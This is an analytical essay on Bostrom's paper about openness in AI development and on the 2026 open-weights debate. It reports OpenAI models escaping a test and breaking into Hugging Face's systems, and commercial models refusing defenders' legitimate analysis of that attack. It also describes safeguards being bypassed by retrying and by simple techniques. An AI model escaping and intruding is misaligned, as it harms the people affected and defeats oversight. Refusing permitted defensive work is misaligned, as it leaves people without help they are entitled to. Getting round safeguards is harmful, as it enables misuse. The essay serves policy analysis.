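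Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such finding depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are compared. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for how strongly each question attracts particular wrong answers. They measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of texts, because texts that share patterns compress better together. They then compared the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. The excess in shared errors was about half as large for the most different pairs of models as for the most similar pairs, though the overall association was weak.

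These results support Bostrom's doubt that many AIs would provide many independent safeguards. They also suggest that openness would destroy less diversity than he supposed, because models from separate companies are already quite similar. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns wrong answers on tests rather than failures of control.

Different AIs could also fail together by interacting in unexpected ways. Bostrom mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which fairly simple trading algorithms played a part. Even a stable balance between AIs might end if one makes a decisive technological breakthrough. If a balance did help, a single developer could create one by building several AIs with matched abilities, although these might be more alike than AIs from different developers.

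Bostrom describes assumptions under which openness would help. Perhaps AIs of the same design are safe enough together if their goals differ. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would have to sacrifice some of its own interests to do so. The AIs might then compete to offer people good deals, as companies do. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, Bostrom suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to seek safety by siding with a strong power.

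### What outsiders can contribute

Openness lets outside experts work on both an AI's safety and its capability, so Bostrom looks for reasons why their help might benefit safety more. One is that developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because they get quick and objective feedback when a system doesn't work but may not when it is unsafe. Outsiders are less exposed to a team's groupthink and can correct its optimism. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists gave a view from outside the group of flu researchers doing the work.

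Outsiders may also care more about safety because it is a public good, while a developer has private reasons to work on capability. But volunteers may find capability work more fun, or a better way to show off their skill. Outsiders could also dilute an unusually altruistic team's focus on safety, though Bostrom warns that most teams will consider themselves unusually altruistic whether or not they are.

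These are plausible reasons for a positive effect, but Bostrom offers no evidence of its size. The benefit also doesn't always require public release. A developer could give selected researchers access to a system without giving competitors its code, and Bostrom favours this kind of partial openness. If it works well, it provides most of the safety benefit without making the race closer.

Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public a clearer view of what is coming, so they can plan for it and put more money into safety when the risk looks high. It also helps a government see when to take over a leading project. Sharing code would make such a takeover harder, because AI development would spread across more groups and countries. Bostrom is unsure whether government control would be good, since that depends partly on who would otherwise be in charge. But he tentatively judges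 that giving many actors more foresight would help with the political problem.

### Promising to share the benefits

Present openness could also make future openness more likely, if it becomes a professional norm or if developers make promises that they cannot easily break. This would keep the race close in later years. But it could also build trust, and a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety in order to win. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity. Bostrom suggests other ways to lower enmity, including joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration and competitors owning stock in one another.

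*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) develops this idea of a shared stake. Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government rules and let investors from around the world buy shares, including governments that compete with the host country. In one version, investors from any single country could own up to about 20% of the company. Rivals would then get some of the profits and votes, which might make them less willing to join a risky race. Bostrom does not present the proposal as a continuation of his work on openness, and he cites the earlier paper only on information security.

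Shared ownership could reduce the motive to rush without giving rivals the leader's code, so it avoids the main drawback of openness. Bostrom again stresses that a frontrunner may need time to pause, though he does not decide between one company and several. He admits that foreign investment would not currently persuade rival powers to give up their own projects, because owning shares would not reassure a country that fears military weakness. But he thinks rivals might slow down if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme existential risk.

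Investors would also need to trust the host government not to seize the company. Bostrom considers treaties, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that would stop the company's data centres unless enough countries regularly approved their operation. In a preamble on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he proposed the model so it could be compared with others, not because he was highly confident in it.

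### Verdicts on each kind of openness

Bostrom's verdicts differ because some kinds of openness help competitors much more than others do:

| Kind of openness | Main benefit | Main concern | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and code | Spreads useful technology and makes monopoly less likely | Makes the final race closer | Good in the near term, possibly harmful late in the race |
| Data | Similar to science and code | Privacy | Similar to science and code, but often less important for research |
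| Safety methods | Lets others use and improve them | May reveal other technical information | Good if little else leaks out |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Helps society prepare | May make the race more dangerous | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust and helps projects with widely attractive goals | None specified | Generally good |

The verdict on science and code depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, anything developers publish now may reach everyone before the final stage anyway. A project could then publish early, when openness does little harm, and stop before the race becomes critical. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, outlined such a plan in an email that Willison (2024) quotes.

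But if a project can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, so the plan gives up one of the main reasons for openness, preventing a monopoly. A binding promise would still help prevent a monopoly, but it would also keep the race close at the end. Bostrom adds that closing may be harder than opening, in which case starting closed leaves a project more options. The plan also requires a project to recognise the critical stage in advance, because anything it publishes shortly beforehand could still help its rivals catch up.

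A developer could partly avoid this dilemma by making a binding promise to share ownership or profits while keeping its code secret. This would not help people who want to use or change the technology themselves, and giving people that ability was part of what OpenAI's founders promised.

In *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom published by the Future of Life Institute, Victoria Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She looked for a compromise on how much code to release. She thought that releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it, but that releasing none would be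 impractical and a missed opportunity for safety.

Krakovna proposed that developers publish the code that specifies a system's objective and keep the optimisation code secret. Outsiders could then check whether the objective represents society's values without learning how to build the system. This would work best if the objective code were short and readable. In current language models, much of what developers want is implicit in training examples and human ratings, and a model may not learn the goal they intended. Publishing the objective would therefore help outsiders judge a developer's intentions, but they would still need to test the finished system to learn how it behaves.

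## What happened after 2017, and what the analysis says about open weights

### How OpenAI opened, closed and partly reopened

OpenAI came close to following the plan that Bostrom considered, in which a project starts open and closes before the critical stage. In March 2024, after Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Sutskever had told Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, which did not require sharing the science. Musk replied "Yup". VentureBeat quotes a passage of the email in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

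There is no evidence that Bostrom's paper prompted this, and the email probably came first. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates the email to 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Bostrom's technical report is dated only 2016, but it was out by 3 August, when Krakovna cited it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety and policy to become more important. The following year it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published those weights 264 days after announcing the model (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). OpenAI later kept the weights of its main models private. On 5 August 2025 it released open weights again with gpt-oss, but kept its strongest models closed. Before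 the release, it tested how gpt-oss behaved when deliberately retrained for harmful purposes.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for closing. It had concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year and a for-profit company to raise the money, and a company with investors has a motive to keep its methods secret. Whatever the reason, OpenAI reversed its early policy without much difficulty. This supports Bostrom's point that openness is a weak promise to share advanced AI if a developer can end it at will.

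Bostrom's paper seems to have had a modest influence. EconPapers, an index that mainly covers economics, records 14 citations of it. Chatham House cites it as evidence of how open AI development still was in 2017. Commey does not cite it in a recent model of release decisions.

### How weights differ from code

Bostrom discusses source code, science and data, but he has no category for trained weights. Code and published methods help a rival build a system, but the rival still has to pay for the training. Weights are the product of that training. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model Kimi K2.5, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without repeating that work.

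Open-weight releases do not usually include everything a developer would need to train the next model. None of the 16 notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Open weights therefore make developers' current capabilities more equal but do less to equalise how fast they improve, whereas Bostrom expected shared code to do both.

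Scott Alexander made a similar distinction in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew about computing power, training and scaling. They had assumed AI would consist of algorithms "that could simply leak", so anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. Now people can use an open model but not improve on it, which he finds less frightening. He is neutral about open weights, though he doubts they will last. This revision affects Bostrom's argument less than Alexander's, because Bostrom had already considered that computing power might be the bottleneck.

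Alexander's claim that people cannot improve on open weights is too strong. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, and two months later it announced GLM-5.3, which was far better at hacking. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed every gain to post-training, the training that follows the first and usually most expensive stage. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) also reports the shared base. Another developer could have tried something similar with the published GLM-5.2 weights if it had enough skill, computing power and suitable training tasks, such as the controlled exercises in finding software flaws described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

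Developers can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The company that runs a closed model can limit or cut off access to its outputs, but nobody can do so once the weights are public.

Both methods mostly help developers who are behind. A laboratory ahead of every open model gains little from a weaker model's weights. But if the leader released its own best weights, its rivals could start their next round of improvements from the same model, and Bostrom's concern about a closer race would apply almost unchanged.

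### How far open models are behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's combined capability index. The average gap is 8 points, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier.

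The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. But a later comparison in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

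All these estimates use release dates and ignore models that laboratories keep for internal use, so the real lead of the closed laboratories may be longer.

According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), the top eight models on one leaderboard in October 2026 were all closed. The rival that limits a leader's ability to pause is therefore probably another closed laboratory. Open weights matter more if the closed laboratories agree to stop together. If they all paused for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example and open developers kept up their pace, the open developers would reach the paused level after about four months. But they might also slow down. US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American frontier models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and during a pause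 there would be less to copy.

Anthropic has already tried a limited kind of delay. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, but gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report published by Anthropic. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, in late August, so the defenders' head start lasted between four and five months. Anthropic delayed a release but did not stop development. Stopping would have set it back further in the race.

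There is less evidence that open or foreign rivals make developers refuse to slow down. Axios reported that some American laboratories were slowing releases for security reasons while Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead". But Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies warned that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". The letter uses foreign competition as a reason not to regulate, which is a weaker claim than that rivals leave no time for safety work.

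### Power and outside research

Open weights reduce a few companies' control over the use of AI. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, though, and Mozilla signed the industry letter. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, which fits Bostrom's expectation that free copies would spread useful technology.

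Large models are much harder to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so a small organisation can make little direct use of a free download. In Mozilla's survey, developers most often named infrastructure and computing costs as a challenge. Training a new frontier model takes far more resources, and open weights do little to make those resources more widely available.

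A developer can also stop releasing weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI lists Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface that Meta controls. People can keep the models they have already downloaded, which makes each release a credible promise to share that model. But a release doesn't oblige the developer to share the next model, and Bostrom was mainly concerned with who would control far more advanced AI.

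Bostrom hoped that outside experts would correct a developer's optimism about safety. Open weights let them examine a model's internal calculations and test whether its safeguards survive further training. The AI Security Institute says that some safety research, including part of its own team's work on model transparency, requires access to weights. This research uses models some months behind the frontier, and how much it has improved safety is unknown. The partial openness that Bostrom prefers would avoid a public release, but the developer would choose which outsiders could look for its mistakes.

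Bostrom's worry that many AIs could share the same control flaw applies even more directly to open weights than to open code, because every copy of the weights starts out identical. A flaw in a closed model also affects all its customers, but the developer can fix it for everyone at once, while nobody can do this for privately held copies of an open model.

### Misuse and the impossibility of recall

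Bostrom's paper says little about misuse by ordinary users. He lists some malicious uses but does not examine what happens when anyone can privately run a capable AI system. When he discusses reversing openness, he means that a developer stops publishing new work, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has already released.

The company behind a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse this training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

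Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Blanco also reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's reply that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

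Alexander expects misuse to become visible before it becomes catastrophic. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would lead governments to act in time. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing fast, so there might be no small attack first.

Another problem for his view is that released weights cannot be recalled. A government that bans open weights after an attack can stop new releases, but the model used in the attack will keep working on private computers. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is therefore safest when the next few months of releases cannot enable a disaster much worse than the first.

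### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's model compares four policies for a laboratory that already has a potentially dangerous AI: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost none. If the laboratory withholds the weights, skilled adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model. Each group finds one at a constant rate *λ* per year. Releasing the weights then adds the following to its expected capability at time *t*:

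*q* · e^(−*λt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With these rates and *q* = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The adversaries gain less because they are more likely to have found a substitute already. But casual attackers, who have almost no chance of finding one, gain nearly the full 1.

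Early access for defenders works only if they install protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders install protections at rate *μ* and the public release comes after *τ* years, the probability of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is now the adversaries' rate. If defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about a year, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time. On this measure, the 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview matter only to the extent that defenders fixed them before attackers had a similar model.

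In Commey's main example, early access for defenders is best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, release with safeguards is best in 33% of combinations and controlled access in 32%.

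Commey models the impossibility of recalling released weights as a one-time penalty. In the main example, the penalty for release with safeguards is 0.38, and controlled access would become the better policy if that rose to about 0.73. Someone who thinks released weights might contribute to human extinction would set the penalty much higher. Its size is an assumption, so the model can't be used to determine who is right. The model also starts with a finished AI, so it leaves out the race to build one, which was Bostrom's main concern.

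### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The letter on NVIDIA's website is dated 24 July 2026 and lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. By early August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. They also consider it risky to depend on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

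NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, as Fortune (2026) reported. NVIDIA also told Axios that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems". This is true, but it does not address the objection from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody can revoke or update released weights. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

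A real incident supports the signatories' claim about defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. Commey notes that an organisation could instead keep a vetted model for such emergencies without anyone publishing the weights. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware group can.

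Anthropic does not oppose all open weights. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, and Alexander quotes Anthropic's support for open models without dangerous capabilities. He adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so this condition could exclude most future frontier releases. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from February 2026, offers a compromise that ties each model's degree of openness to an assessment of its risks. Developers could then release weaker models and hold back the most dangerous ones, but this requires a common standard for what counts as too dangerous, and the paper found that none existed.

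The US government considered banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open models either, so developers still largely decided whether to release weights.
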